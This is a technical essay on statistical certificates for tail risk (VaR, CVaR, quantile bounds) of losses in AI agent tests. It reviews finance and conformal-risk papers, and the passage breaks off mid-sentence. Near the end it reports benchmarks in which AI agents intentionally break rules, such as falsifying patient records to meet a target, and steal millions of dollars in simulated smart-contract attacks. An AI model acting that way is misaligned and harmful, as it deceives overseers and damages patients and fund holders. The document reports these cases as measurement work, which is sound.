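The idea of averaging VaR between two levels comes from *Robustness and sensitivity analysis of risk measurement procedures* (Cont, Deguest and Scandolo, 2010). The paper starts with 1,000 loss scenarios for a derivatives portfolio at Société Générale. VaR at the 99% level is close to expected shortfall, at $8.9 million and $9.3 million respectively. The paper then adds a single new loss. However large that loss is, VaR can change only by a limited amount, but expected shortfall rises in proportion to the loss.

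They call an estimate robust if small changes in the loss distribution cause only small changes in the estimate's distribution. Moving a tiny probability to an enormous loss counts as a small change. For a measure that spreads its weight over a range of quantile levels, they prove that the usual sample estimate is robust exactly when the measure puts no weight on levels near 0 and 1. Such a measure is subadditive exactly when its weights never decrease towards the worse losses. The two requirements conflict, because a weight that never decreases and is zero near level 1 must be zero everywhere.

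Without a ceiling on the loss, no subadditive measure in this family has a useful distribution-free certificate. Subadditivity requires weights that never decrease, so the worst share p of cases gets a total weight of at least p. Moving a share p of a nonnegative loss to M then makes the measure at least pM, as it does for the mean, so the earlier proof rules out a finite upper bound here too.

An average that stops at a chosen quantile is not subadditive, so a developer who tests agents separately and adds the results can underestimate their combined risk. Suppose two independent agents each lose 100 hours in 0.8% of runs and nothing otherwise. The average of the quantiles from 0.95 to 0.99 is zero for each agent. When both run, the chance of at least one loss is about 1.6%, and the same average for their total loss is 14.8 hours.

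Cont and colleagues think the conflict is a reason to stop requiring subadditivity. They cite research finding that VaR is subadditive in most practical applications, and other work showing that combining very heavy-tailed risks can increase the danger. That defence applies better to portfolios of market risks than to the two agents, whose losses are rare but not heavy-tailed.

A robust measure may also not be certifiable with a given number of runs. Cont and colleagues point out that if an average leaves out less than the top 1/n of levels, its estimate from n runs is indistinguishable from the ordinary estimate of expected shortfall. An average up to γ = 0.9995 is robust in their sense, but about 6,000 runs are needed for the largest loss to bound it with 95% confidence.

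The breakdown point is the share of the data that someone must corrupt to move an estimate without limit. *Evaluating Range Value at Risk Forecasts* (2019) gives it as zero for expected shortfall, and its formulas give 5% for VaR at level 0.95 and 1% for the average of VaR over levels 0.95 to 0.99. With 1,000 runs, someone would have to corrupt roughly 50 losses to move the VaR estimate without limit and roughly 10 to move the average, but only one to move the estimate of expected shortfall. But an extreme loss in an AI test may be a real disaster rather than a recording error, and a robust estimate limits the influence of both.

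### Median shortfall

Kou and colleagues propose replacing the mean of the worst 1−β fraction of cases with their median. This median shortfall is VaR at level (1+β)/2, because half of the worst cases lie above it. At β = 0.95 it is the 97.5th percentile, and with 1,000 runs the 984th smallest loss bounds it with 95% confidence. The coding agent's median shortfall is 1 hour, compared with a CVaR of 2.8 hours.

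Kou and colleagues mainly argue that, under regulation, two banks with the same portfolio should hold about the same capital, even if they use different models that the data can't tell apart. They report that even 5,000 daily observations, about 20 years of data, can't reliably distinguish an exponential tail from a power-law tail. In their comparison of four distributions scaled to have the same variance, expected shortfall at the 99.6% level varied by 1.44 standard deviations and median shortfall by 0.75. Regulators haven't settled on one measure. Wang's *Robustness issues on risk measures* lists VaR for the EU's Solvency II insurance rules, expected shortfall for the Swiss Solvency Test and both for Basel IV.

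### Ignoring the disasters

One objection to these measures is that they leave out the rare, severe losses that make people want a tail measure. Suppose one in ten of the coding agent's 10-hour runs, or one run in 1,000 overall, destroyed a company's database instead. The average from 0.95 to 0.99 and the median shortfall would both stay at 1 hour, however much the database was worth.

Kou and Peng concede that median shortfall doesn't measure the risk beyond its level, but reply that expected shortfall can also fail to reveal a huge loss. In their example, a loss grows while its probability shrinks just enough to keep expected shortfall the same. In our terms, a one-in-1,000 chance of losing 10,000 hours and a one-in-a-million chance of losing 10 million each add 200 hours to CVaR at level 0.95. He, Kou and Peng (2022), in *Risk Measures*, repeat the example when they argue for median shortfall.

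This reply is only partly convincing. CVaR doesn't show how large the rare loss is, but the loss does raise CVaR by 200 hours, while median shortfall doesn't change.

The tester doesn't know how much a rare disaster contributes to CVaR. A test of 1,000 runs can easily miss a disaster that happens once in 1,000 runs, and the CVaR estimate then leaves it out, even though the measure's name suggests that it covers the whole tail. Someone who reports an average up to the 99th percentile makes no claim about the worst 1%.

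This reply works only if developers don't also use the measure as a target for tuning. Embrechts, Schied and Wang (2018) found in *Robustness in the Optimization of Risk Measures* that, in many simple problems, minimizing VaR generally gives solutions that are not robust, while minimizing expected shortfall gives robust ones. A developer who tunes an agent to reduce its losses up to the 99th percentile has no incentive to reduce those above it, and may make them worse. It therefore makes sense to tune the agent on an estimate of CVaR, which doesn't need to be certified for that purpose, and then to certify quantiles of the finished system's losses on fresh runs.

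### A report that needs no ceiling

Instead of a single summary number, the tester can report upper bounds on the loss within a chosen share of runs (quantile bounds) and on the share of runs whose harm exceeds a chosen threshold (exceedance rates). The developer should choose the quantile levels and harm thresholds before the test, and base the thresholds on practical consequences, such as the longest repair that a team can absorb in a working day.

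For the same typical sample from the coding agent as before, four such bounds could be:

| Quantity | Observed in 1,000 runs | Certified upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 95th percentile | 1 hour | 1 hour |
| 99th percentile | 1 hour | 10 hours |
| Share of runs above 1 hour | 1% | 2.0% |
| Share of runs above 10 hours | 0 | 0.44% |

Each bound fails with probability at most 0.0125, so all four hold at once with 95% confidence. Users can later check the bounds by counting runs, which is one reason Kou and Peng prefer quantiles to expected shortfall. For a service handling 10,000 tasks a day, the bound in the last row allows up to 44 runs a day above 10 hours.

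The same 0.44% applies to losses above 100 hours or a million hours, because every such loss is also above 10 hours. The test gives no lower figure for these more severe harms because none of them occurred in it. To certify at 95% confidence that at most one run in 10,000 has a loss above 100 hours, the developer would need about 30,000 runs without such a loss.

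## Replacing the ceiling with an assumption about the tail

To bound CVaR itself, rather than a capped or shortened version of it, a tester has to know something about losses that the test may have missed. The tester needs a limit, known before the test, on how much the worst share ε of cases can add to the mean. For the test to be useful, this limit must shrink to zero as ε does. A ceiling B on losses gives a limit of εB. Several weaker assumptions are also sufficient. Their limits shrink more slowly, but they allow losses of any size.

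### A known limit on a moment

Suppose the loss is never negative and the tester knows that the mean of X^p is at most M, for some power p above 1. Let m be the average loss in the worst share ε of cases. These cases alone add at least ε × m^p to the mean of X^p, because the average of a p-th power is at least the p-th power of the average. Therefore m is at most (M/ε)^(1/p), and the worst share ε of cases adds at most

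M^(1/p) × ε^(1−1/p) / (1−β)

to CVaR. In the simple certificate based on the largest of 1,000 losses, ε is 0.003, or 6% of the tail at β = 0.95. With the moment limit in place of the ceiling, that certificate becomes

U = 0.94 × X_(n) + M^(1/p) × 0.003^(1−1/p) / 0.05.

The table evaluates the second term for M^(1/p) = 10 hours. For p = 2, this means the mean of the squared loss is at most 100.

| Power p | Most that the worst 0.3% can add to CVaR | Bound on CVaR with no test at all | Runs needed to halve the second column |
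|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11.0 hours | 44.7 hours | 4 times as many |
| 1.5 | 28.8 hours | 73.7 hours | 8 times as many |
| 1.1 | 117.9 hours | 152.3 hours | 2,048 times as many |
| 1 | 200 hours | 200 hours | no number is enough |

The third column comes from a lemma in *Optimal Best-Arm Identification Methods for Tail-Risk Measures* (Agrawal, Koolen and Juneja, 2020). The lemma is the same formula with ε equal to 1−β. A moment limit bounds CVaR before any testing, and testing then tightens the bound. A clean record of 1,000 runs reduces the bound by three quarters at p = 2, but by less than a quarter at p = 1.1. At p = 1 the tester knows only a limit on the mean, and the whole mean could come from one arbitrarily rare loss, so testing doesn't tighten the bound.

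For the coding agent, whose largest observed loss is 10 hours, the certificate at p = 2 is 9.4 + 11.0 = 20.4 hours. This is much better than the 69 hours from a ceiling of 1,000 hours, but it relies on a different kind of assumption. A mean square of at most 100 allows a one-in-1,000 loss of up to 316 hours and a one-in-a-million loss of up to 10,000 hours. Rarer losses can be larger, but the limit rises slowly enough that their maximum contribution to CVaR falls.

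No valid rule can give a bound below 11.0 hours after 1,000 losses of zero. A system that loses 183 hours in just under 0.3% of runs and otherwise loses nothing satisfies the moment limit and has a CVaR of almost 11 hours, but it still shows no losses in 1,000 runs more than 5% of the time.

### Light tails

A stronger assumption is that the loss X is sub-Gaussian, meaning its tails are no heavier than a normal distribution's. Formally, the mean of exp(λ(X−μ)) is at most exp(λ²σ²/2) for every λ, where μ is the mean loss and σ is a known constant. The average loss in the worst share ε of cases is then at most μ + σ√(2 ln(1/ε)), or μ + 3.4σ at ε = 0.003. With σ = 10 hours, the coding agent's certificate falls to about 12 hours. Sub-exponential losses satisfy the same inequality only for λ between −1/b and 1/b, so their tails can be as heavy as an exponential distribution's. If b is also 10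 hours, the certificate is about 14 hours.

These bounds are low because the assumption is almost as restrictive as a ceiling. If σ is 10 hours, the assumption implies that a loss at least 100 hours above the mean has a probability of at most 2 in 10²². Few people could defend that figure for an agent with access to a production database.

Kolla and colleagues derived CVaR bounds for sub-Gaussian and sub-exponential losses, but a tester can't use them as certificates. A certificate must limit the chance that the sample's CVaR is too low, and these bounds limit only the chance that it is too high. They also depend on the unknown probability density near the quantile. The sub-Gaussian result has a further condition that no loss can meet. At β = 0.95, it requires the 95th percentile to be more than 2.45σ above the mean, but a continuous sub-Gaussian loss can't have its 95th percentile that high.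 The condition in the sub-exponential result contradicts that result's assumption in the same way.

A later paper, *Concentration bounds for CVaR estimation* (Prashanth, Jagannathan and Kolla, 2019), proved a bound for light-tailed losses that covers errors in both directions and doesn't have this condition. The bound still contains a constant that depends on the loss distribution.

### Trimming the largest losses

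For heavy tails, Prashanth and colleagues assume only that the loss is continuous and that its p-th moment is below a known M, with p above 1 and at most 2. Their estimator adds up the losses above the sample quantile and divides by n(1−β), but it leaves out the i-th loss if that loss exceeds

(M × i / ln(1/δ))^(1/p).

With M = 100, p = 2 and δ = 0.05, the cut-off is 5.8 hours for the first run and 183 hours for the thousandth. The 183 hours matches the hardest case above because ln(1/δ)/n is about 0.003 here. The moment limit controls how much lies above this rising cut-off. The theorem gives the rate at which the error shrinks, but again with an unspecified constant that depends on the distribution, so a tester who knows M and p can compute the estimate but not its margin of error.

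Kagrecha, Nair and Jagannathan (2019), in *Distribution oblivious, risk-aware algorithms for multi-armed bandits with unbounded rewards*, do give explicit constants. They lower every loss above b to b and compute the sample's CVaR. The error then reaches Δ with probability at most

6 × exp(−n(1−β)Δ² / (48b²)),

provided that b is large enough for the clipping itself to cost at most Δ/2. When p is 2, this requires b to be above 2M/(Δ(1−β)). For M = 100 and an error of 10 hours, b is 400 hours, and 95% confidence takes about 7.4 million runs. The simple certificate needed 1,000 runs to limit the unseen tail's contribution to 11 hours, so most of this number comes from a loose proof.

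Their main aim was to avoid needing M. They set b to n^q, for some q below one half, so that the cap eventually becomes large enough for any loss with a finite p-th moment. This can take a very large number of runs. With q = 1/4, the cap is only 5.6 hours after 1,000 runs, and in the example it reaches 400 hours after 25.6 billion. The tester can't work out when the guarantee begins without knowing M. This matters less for their actual problem, which is to pick the best of several options with a fixed number of trials. Knowing that the chance of a wrong choice tends to zero is useful there, even if its current size is unknown. Agrawal and colleagues show that if the distributions were unrestricted, a method that must choose correctly with a stated probability would need an infinite number of samples on average.

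### The best possible rate

In *Optimal Nonparametric Estimation of the Expected Shortfall Risk*, Bartl and Eckstein (2026) examine how accurate any CVaR estimate can be. They simulated a Pareto loss with a tail index of 2.2, whose true CVaR, the average over the worst 10% of cases, is about 5.2. They drew a million samples of 3,250 losses each and computed the ordinary sample CVaR, which one huge loss can dominate. In 13,637 of them the estimate was off by more than 1, and it once came out at 99.

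The paper's estimator splits the sample into blocks, computes the CVaR of each, and finds two quantiles near the middle of these block values. If the full-sample CVaR doesn't lie between them, the estimator replaces it with the nearer quantile. The number of errors above 1 fell to 1,568, and the largest estimate was 7.8.

The theorem requires a finite "tail standard deviation", the standard deviation of the excess over the quantile divided by 1−β. It also requires the quantile curve Q(p) to have a slope of at most L near level β. The error is then of order σ√(log(1/δ)/n) plus a term of order L × log(1/δ)/n, where σ is now the tail standard deviation. The first term is provably optimal up to a constant factor.

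This is an excellent estimate, but it is not a certificate unless the tester knows σ and L. Even then, the proof's constants require about 1.5 million runs for 95% confidence at β = 0.95, though Bartl and Eckstein expect better constants are possible. The coding agent doesn't meet the assumptions in any case, because its quantile curve jumps from 0 to 1 hour at level 0.90.

### Trimming is unnecessary for an upper bound

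Trimming keeps an estimate from being far too high, but it does nothing to prevent one that is too low, which is the worse error for a safety certificate. Bartl and Eckstein note that simply taking the median of the block values often underestimates the risk.

When losses can't be negative, the plain average already behaves well in the direction that matters. A huge loss in the sample only pushes the average up, and a moment limit controls how much missing losses can pull it down. Eshima, Esposito and Paudice (2026), in *A One-Sided McDiarmid-Type Inequality for Heavy Tails via Reverse KL Tensorization*, report a result by Aminian from the same year that makes this exact, and extend it from averages to more general functions of the data. If the p-th moment is at most M, with p above 1 and at most 2, then with probability at least 1−δ

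mean ≤ sample average + M^(1/p) × (p/(p−1) × ln(1/δ)/n)^(1−1/p).

The loss may have infinite variance, and the formula contains no unknown constants.

The inequality also bounds CVaR through Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula when it is applied to the excess (X−t)+, with t fixed before the test. With M = 100, p = 2 and 1,000 runs, the margin is 15.5 hours. For the coding agent with t = 1, the sample estimate is 2.8 hours, so the certificate is 18.3 hours, slightly below the simple method's 20.4 hours. The advantage grows with more data because this bound uses all the losses, not just the largest. After 100,000 runs, the certificate would be about 4.3 hours.

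Agrawal and colleagues instead take as their upper bound the largest CVaR of any distribution that satisfies the moment limit and is close enough to the sample in Kullback–Leibler divergence. The worst such distribution needs at most two loss values that the sample doesn't contain. The bound stays valid if the tester looks at the results after every run and stops at will, but this makes it looser. After 1,000 zeros with M = 100 and p = 2, the bound is about 31 hours, compared with 11 for the simple certificate with a fixed number of runs.

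The table sets out what each result assumes and delivers.

| Result | Assumption | Error shrinks like | What a certificate requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kolla and colleagues | Sub-Gaussian or sub-exponential loss | n^(−1/2) for small errors | Not usable: wrong direction |
| Prashanth and colleagues, light tails | Sub-exponential loss | n^(−1/2) for small errors | Tail constants, the quantile, an unspecified constant |
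| Prashanth and colleagues, trimmed | Finite p-th moment | n^(−(1−1/p)) | M, p, an unspecified constant |
| Kagrecha and colleagues, fixed cap | Finite p-th moment | n^(−(1−1/p)/2) | M, p |
| Bartl and Eckstein | Finite tail variance, smooth quantile curve | n^(−1/2) | Tail standard deviation, L |
| Aminian, applied to the excess | Finite p-th moment, no negative losses | n^(−(1−1/p)) | M, p |
| Agrawal and colleagues | Finite p-th moment | (log n / n)^(1−1/p) after a clean record | M, p |

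### Limits without a unit

A moment limit is a number in hours, dollars or some power of them, and a tester may not know what number to choose. Kurtosis avoids this problem. It is the mean fourth power of the distance from the mean, divided by the squared variance, so it is the same whether one measures the loss in hours or minutes. It is 3 for a normal distribution and about 83 for the coding agent's loss.

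Derumigny, Girard and Guyonvarch (2025), in *Can we have it all?*, build confidence intervals for a mean using only a known limit K on the kurtosis. They widen the textbook interval to allow for the difference between the distribution of the sample average and a normal curve. One limit on that difference is 0.469 × K^(3/4)/√n, where n is the number of runs. As n grows, the correction vanishes and the interval becomes the textbook one. But if the correction is too large for the chosen confidence level, the interval is the whole real line. With K = 83 and a two-sided 95% interval, this simple correction is too large until n reaches about 270,000. The paper also gives a sharper correction that requires considerably fewer runs.

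A kurtosis limit has no unit, but it can help bound a mean measured in hours because it rules out rare losses that dominate the variance. If a system loses a fixed amount with a small probability p and nothing otherwise, its kurtosis is about 1/p, however large the amount. A limit of 100 therefore excludes any such system in which the loss occurs in less than about 1% of runs, and a loss that occurs in 1% of runs will almost always appear in a test of 1,000 runs. A tester can then estimate the scale of the losses from the sample, because the assumption excludes the cases in which the losses are too rare to appear reliably. Hammouda and colleagues required a lower limit on the useful share of the sample, which works in a similar way.

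This makes the assumption hard to defend for rare disasters. If one in 1,000 of the coding agent's runs destroyed a valuable database, the kurtosis of its losses would be close to 1,000. For CVaR, the tester would also have to apply the kurtosis limit to the excess over t, which is zero in most runs. With t = 1, the kurtosis is 98 for the coding agent's excess, compared with 83 for its loss.

### Fitting a curve to the tail

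Extreme value theory takes a different approach and assumes a shape for the tail. A theorem named after Pickands, Balkema and de Haan shows that, for a broad class of distributions, the excess over a high threshold u approximately follows a generalized Pareto distribution. For a heavy tail, the chance that the excess is more than y, given that the loss exceeds u, is about

(1 + ky/s)^(−1/k),

where s is a scale and k is the reciprocal of the tail index a. The analyst picks a threshold, fits k and s to the losses above it, and uses the curve to extrapolate.

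If a share ζ of losses exceeds u, and ζ is at least 1−β, the fitted quantile at level β is

q = u + (s/k) × ((ζ/(1−β))^k − 1).

The losses above q also follow a generalized Pareto distribution, with scale s + k(q−u). Its mean is the scale divided by 1−k, so

CVaR = q + (s + k(q−u)) / (1−k),

as long as k is below 1. At k = 1 or above, CVaR is infinite.

Suppose 10% of losses exceed 10 hours and s is 5 hours. With k = 0.5, the 95th percentile is 14.1 hours and CVaR is 28.3 hours. With k = 0.9, the percentile rises only to 14.8 hours, but CVaR rises to 108 hours. CVaR changes far more because it depends on how the curve continues beyond the range of the data, while the percentile lies within that range.

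If the tail's shape were known, the data would be enough to certify CVaR. Suppose losses follow an exact Pareto distribution with a minimum of 1 hour. Their logarithms then follow an exponential distribution, so an exact lower confidence limit for the tail index exists at every sample size. With 1,000 runs, the 95% limit is about 5% below the estimate. An estimated index of 1.5 gives a CVaR estimate of 22 hours and a certificate of 28 hours. At 1.1, the estimate is 168 hours and the certificate is about 425. At 1.05, the lower limit falls below 1 and the certificate is infinite. The calculation relies on the assumed shape instead of a ceiling or moment limit.

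### The shape is only approximate

For real losses, the generalized Pareto shape is exact only in the limit as the threshold rises. Raising the threshold makes the fit less biased but leaves fewer observations to fit. Textbook intervals become correct as the sample and the threshold grow together, but the tester can't tell from this how wrong they are at 1,000 runs.

Sasaki and Wang (2022), in *On Uniform Confidence Intervals for the Tail Index and the Extreme Quantile*, prove that the problem is unavoidable. They consider all distributions whose tails deviate from an exact Pareto by no more than a given amount. Any interval for k (which they call the tail index) with the stated coverage for all of these distributions must be at least about as long as the worst bias the deviation can cause. They therefore widen the usual interval by the largest possible bias. The tester has to assume the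 two constants that determine this bias, one for the size of the deviation and one for how quickly it fades. In their simulations, intervals not adjusted for the bias fell well short of the stated coverage.

A suggested rule of thumb is to allow for a bias of up to 10% of k. If the 50 largest losses give an estimate of k = 0.67, or a tail index of 1.5, the usual 95% interval for k runs up to 0.85, and allowing for bias extends it to 0.92. For a Pareto tail, CVaR is 1/(1−k) times the quantile, which is 3 times the quantile at the estimate, 6.7 times at the top of the usual interval and 12 times at the top of the wider one. Even the wider interval's coverage is guaranteed only in the large-sample limit, and only for tails in the assumed family.

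### An infinite answer under a Pareto model

Cohen (2018), in *Data and uncertainty in extreme risks*, shows how fragile a finite expected shortfall is even when losses are exactly Pareto. He considers every tail index above 1 rather than only the best-fitting one. For each index, he takes the expected shortfall it implies and subtracts a penalty for how badly it fits the data. The largest result is the "data-robust" expected shortfall.

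The penalised worst-case expected shortfall is infinite for every sample, however many runs the tester makes, because the expected shortfall grows without limit as the tail index falls towards 1, while the penalty stays finite. If 1,000 losses give an estimated index of 2, the penalty for an index of 1 corresponds to a likelihood smaller by a factor of about e^193. A model that fits this badly isn't credible, but its penalty is still too small to offset the unbounded expected shortfall.

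The exact certificate for a Pareto loss avoids this because it discards every index below the confidence limit. Cohen is uneasy about that approach too, because it can give a finite expected shortfall arbitrarily far into the tail from a single observation. His remedy, which he calls regularization, excludes models whose misfit exceeds a threshold that grows with the sample size. He accepts the answer only if the maximum lies strictly inside the permitted range, since at the edge the choice of threshold would determine the result. By this standard, n observations can't generally support an expected shortfall over a tail smaller than some constant divided by n. He calls even this optimistic, because it assumes the Pareto model is correct.

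Cohen also extrapolates the quantile from the fitted curve, so VaR has the same problem in his framework if the tail index may be any positive number. The ranked-loss certificate doesn't use a curve, so this result doesn't affect it. The probability of exceeding a given loss doesn't have this problem even in Cohen's framework, because a probability can't be more than 1.

### Data can refute a tail assumption but not confirm it

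A tester who assumes a mean square loss of at most 100 can find out that the assumption is wrong. If the mean square is at most 100, a run exceeds x hours with probability at most 100/x². The chance that at least one of 1,000 runs exceeds 1,414 hours is then at most 5%, so a single run that long refutes the assumption with 95% confidence.

A sample with no extreme loss doesn't confirm an assumed limit on the p-th moment of the loss X. By Bahadur and Savage's argument, applied to X^p in place of X, a large but rare enough loss can raise the moment to any level without appearing in the sample. Agrawal and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty with their own limit. Kurtosis has the same problem, since a one-in-a-million loss can raise it to about a million.

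Assuming a moment limit also means assuming something about losses far too rare to observe in any test. A mean square of at most 100 implies that no more than one run in 10,000 loses over 1,000 hours, and no more than one in 100 million loses over 100,000 hours. Checking the second limit alone would take about 300 million runs without such a loss. Agrawal and colleagues note that analysts can derive a moment limit mathematically for some computer simulations, where the input distributions are known. Analysts don't have known distributions like these for an AI agent working on real software.

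They also mention the pragmatic alternative of estimating the moment from the sample and multiplying it by a generous factor, but acknowledge that justifying this would take further assumptions. In the coding agent example, a typical sample has a mean square of 1.09, which a tenfold margin raises to 10.9, so the simple certificate is about 13 hours. Suppose that one run in 10,000 also loses 10,000 hours. The true CVaR is then 22.8 hours, but about 90% of tests with 1,000 runs contain no such loss. In nearly all of those tests the certificate is too low, although it was supposed to fail at most 5% of the time.

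## AI severity scores with a built-in maximum

Many tests of AI output need no assumption about the tail because the loss is a score that cannot exceed 1. The ceiling is then B = 1 by definition, and every method for bounded losses applies. Published CVaR guarantees for language models get their ceiling this way. These guarantees limit the average score in the tail, which can be a poor guide to the average harm.

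### Filtering toxic replies

Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment*, used toxicity scores between 0 and 1 to calibrate a filter. A language model generates several replies to a prompt, each reply gets a machine score, and the filter keeps those that score below a threshold. The loss is the worst human toxicity rating among the replies it keeps, or zero if it keeps none. Lowering the threshold therefore never increases the loss. The method picks the highest threshold for which an upper bound on CVaR is within the target at that threshold and at every lower one.

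The experiment used 10,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of text openings that can lead a model into toxic language, and 40 replies to each from Llama 2 7B. The classifier Detoxify was used in place of human raters, and versions of it retrained on biased data supplied the machine scores. The threshold was chosen using 60% of the prompts, and the rest were used to measure the result, with δ = 0.05, β from 0.5 to 0.9 and target CVaRs from 0.15 to 0.35.

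The paper compares three bounds. Two start from a DKW or Berk–Jones band and assign the maximum score to the unseen top of the distribution, so both would be infinite without a maximum. With 6,000 prompts, the paper's version of the DKW band leaves 1.75% of the probability at that maximum, which is 17.5% of the tail at β = 0.9. If the maximum is 1, this bound is at least 0.175 even when every reply scores zero, so it cannot meet the lowest target of 0.15.

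The third bound adds 1.645 standard errors to the sample's CVaR. Its theorem assumes that scores lie between two limits, but the formula doesn't use those limits. Chen and colleagues call the assumption a simplification that a longer proof could remove. Like the textbook confidence bound for a mean, the formula is only approximately valid, and after 6,000 scores of zero it gives a bound of zero. On a 0–1 scale that bound can't be far wrong, because a system with a CVaR above 0.005 at β = 0.9 would produce 6,000 zeros in a row less than 5% of the time. If the scale has no maximum, the error could be any size.

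All three methods kept the measured CVaR within the target on the remaining prompts. The third was the least conservative and needed the fewest attempts to produce an acceptable reply. Its advantage grew with β.

*Unsupervised Conformal Inference* (2025) also defines severity on a 0–1 scale. It uses CVaR to compare the answers that a filter keeps with those it discards.

### Adjusting the filter as prompts change

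The same four researchers later dropped the assumption that all prompts come from one fixed distribution. In the method of Chen, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarially Robust Control of Conditional Value-at-Risk Via Rockafellar-Uryasev Conformal Inference*, the threshold changes after every round. If the loss in a round is R, the method computes

c + (R−c)+ / (1−β),

which is Rockafellar and Uryasev's expression with a running guess c in place of t. It lowers the threshold if the result is above the target and raises it if the result is below, and then updates c.

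After T rounds, the CVaR of the T losses that occurred is at most the target plus a constant divided by √T, even if an adversary chooses the prompts. The guarantee covers only losses that have already happened, so a rare disaster missing from the record can't make it false. It still needs a ceiling on losses because the method can react only after a loss, and a single loss of M can add M/((1−β)T) to the CVaR of the record. If M is at most 1, this effect shrinks as T grows, but if M has no limit, one loss can raise the CVaR by any amount, no matter how many good rounds came before it.

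The margin is also large. For a 0–1 score and β = 0.85, the constants in the paper's theorems give a margin of roughly 15/√T, or 0.15 after 10,000 rounds. On a scale from 0 to 1,000, the same margin would be about 150.

The method did much better than this in practice. With Llama 3.2-3B, a target of 0.1 and Detoxify again in place of human raters, the measured CVaR settled near 0.1, even when the experiment selected more and more toxic replies. The 2025 method chose a fixed threshold from the first 1,000 samples and kept the CVaR well below the target by rejecting more replies than necessary.

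Chen and colleagues also tested the method on a portfolio of US shares and Treasury bonds from 1991 to 2025. The loss was the negative of the daily log return, which has no built-in maximum, so its range has to be assumed.

### A ceiling from past data

Yeh, Christianson and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Risk Training*, extended conformal risk control from the mean to CVaR by applying it to Rockafellar and Uryasev's expression at a fixed t. As in the original method, they assign the unseen case its maximum value, and the guarantee holds only on average. They also train the model and the risk rule together, so the model learns to perform well under the risk limit.

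Yeh and colleagues' CVaR experiment concerns battery storage rather than AI text. A neural network forecasts electricity prices, and a battery operator uses the forecasts to buy and sell power. A setting λ between 0 and 1 scales every trade, and the loss is the money lost over a day. This definition sets no maximum loss. They used 100λ as the ceiling because full-scale trades had never lost more than 100 in their training and validation data. By Bahadur and Savage's argument, past losses can't establish such a limit. A larger price spike could push losses above the ceiling and invalidate the CVaR guarantee.

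The ceiling also restricts trading. If the operator calibrates on 365 days with β = 0.99 and t = 0, the unseen day adds 100λ × 100/366, or about 27λ, to the average. To meet a target of 2, the operator has to scale trades down to about 7% of full size, even if no calibration day lost money.

In the tests, the measured CVaR stayed within targets of 2, 5 and 10 at levels 0.9, 0.95 and 0.99. Training the model and the rule together raised average profit by 7.2% to 22.6% compared with applying the rule to an already trained model. In a second experiment, on finding growths in colonoscopy images, the loss is the share of affected pixels that the model misses, so it cannot exceed 1. That experiment controlled only the mean loss.

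### What a top grade means

Scores for harm by AI agents usually have a top grade but no true maximum, unlike the share of pixels a model misses, which can't exceed 100%.

Some of these scores measure how fully an agent carries out a harmful task. *Differential Harm Propensity in Personalized LLM Agents* (2026) uses AgentHarm, a benchmark whose 0–1 "harm score" records how well the agent satisfied a rubric for the task. *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026) grades agents that operate a computer from 0 to 100, where 100 means the agent fully and unambiguously performed harmful behaviour. Completion has a true maximum because a task can't be more than finished, but there is no such limit on the harm it causes. On a pure completion scale, an agent that finishes a petty fraud scores higher than one that gets halfway through an attack on a hospital.

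Other scales grade the consequences. *Safe for Whom?* (2025) rates the potential harm of advice to users from 1 to 7, with death, permanent disability and complete financial ruin all rated 7. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026) grades an agent's actions from L0 to L6. The grade depends on whether the environment offers a way to reverse the action, whether the action affects other people and whether it gives anyone new access. L6 is a chain of increasingly severe actions. Sharing confidential files with an outsider is L5, whether the agent shares one file or a thousand.

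*A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) uses a severity scale from 0 to 5. It tests agents in 40 workplace scenarios with a performance target that honest work may not reach. Grades of 3 and above mean the agent broke the rules intentionally, for example by falsifying patient records. The top grade does not limit how much damage the falsified records could do.

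Xiao, Killian and colleagues built SCONE-bench, which measures how many dollars agents steal in simulated attacks on smart contracts, programs that hold and move funds on a blockchain. The scoring rule sets no maximum, although an agent can steal only the funds within its reach.

*CyberChainBench* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives the same kind of theft a bounded score. It divides the agent's profit by what the real attacker made and counts any ratio above 1 as 1.

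### When the score stops rising

If harm can keep growing after the score reaches its maximum, the score is a loss capped by the rubric. The certificate then doesn't cover the harm above the cap, which test data can't bound. Readers can see a cap of 100 hours in the report, but they may mistake a toxicity score of 1 for the worst possible outcome.

On one SCONE-bench problem, GPT-5 stole $1.12 million and Claude Opus 4.5 stole $3.5 million, because Opus attacked many more of the contracts with the same flaw. A success rate counts both runs as 1, which Xiao and colleagues give as a reason to report the dollars stolen.

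Toxicity scores can also cluster near their maximum. When Chen and colleagues looked for reasonable targets in their 2025 study, they dropped the worst 1% of responses and still found a CVaR of about 0.81. That leaves little room for the score to distinguish a very toxic reply from one that is far more harmful.

### Converting a score into harm

Suppose a reader of the certificate thinks harm is a function g of the score, and a higher score never means less harm. Applying g to an upper bound on a quantile of the score then gives an upper bound on the same quantile of harm.

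To prove this, let U be an upper bound on the β-quantile of the score. Whenever the bound is correct, at least a share β of runs score at most U, and each of those runs has a harm of at most g(U). The β-quantile of harm is the smallest value that at least a share β of runs don't exceed, so it is at most g(U). The bound on harm holds with the same confidence as the bound on the score. The tester doesn't need to know g, so readers who disagree about g can each apply their own version to the same certificate.

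CVaR doesn't convert this way, because it averages the scores before anyone applies g. Suppose harm is 10^(6s), where s is the score, so that harm is 1 at a score of 0, 1,000 at 0.5 and 1 million at 1. On a scale with seven evenly spaced grades, such as L0 to L6, each grade is ten times as harmful as the one below.

Let 5% of system A's runs score 0.5 and the rest score 0. Let 2.5% of system B's runs score 1 and the rest score 0. The worst 5% of A's runs all score 0.5, while the worst 5% of B's are half zeros and half ones.

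| Measure | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| CVaR of the score at level 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| CVaR of harm at level 0.95 | 1,000 | 500,000.5 |
| 98th percentile of the score | 0.5 | 1 |
| 98th percentile of harm | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |

Systems A and B have the same score CVaR, but B's harm CVaR is about 500 times A's. For both, applying the formula to the 98th percentile of the score gives the 98th percentile of harm.

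We can make the same comparison with any two scores by splitting one system's tail equally between them and putting all of the other's at their midpoint. The two systems have equal harm CVaRs in every such case only if g is a straight line. Converting hours to minutes therefore keeps equal CVaRs equal, but changing the relative distances between grades can make them differ.

### What a score certificate implies about harm

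A bound on the score's CVaR does give some information about harm if we know g. For a curve that bends upward, like the one in the example, a score CVaR of c means that the harm CVaR is between

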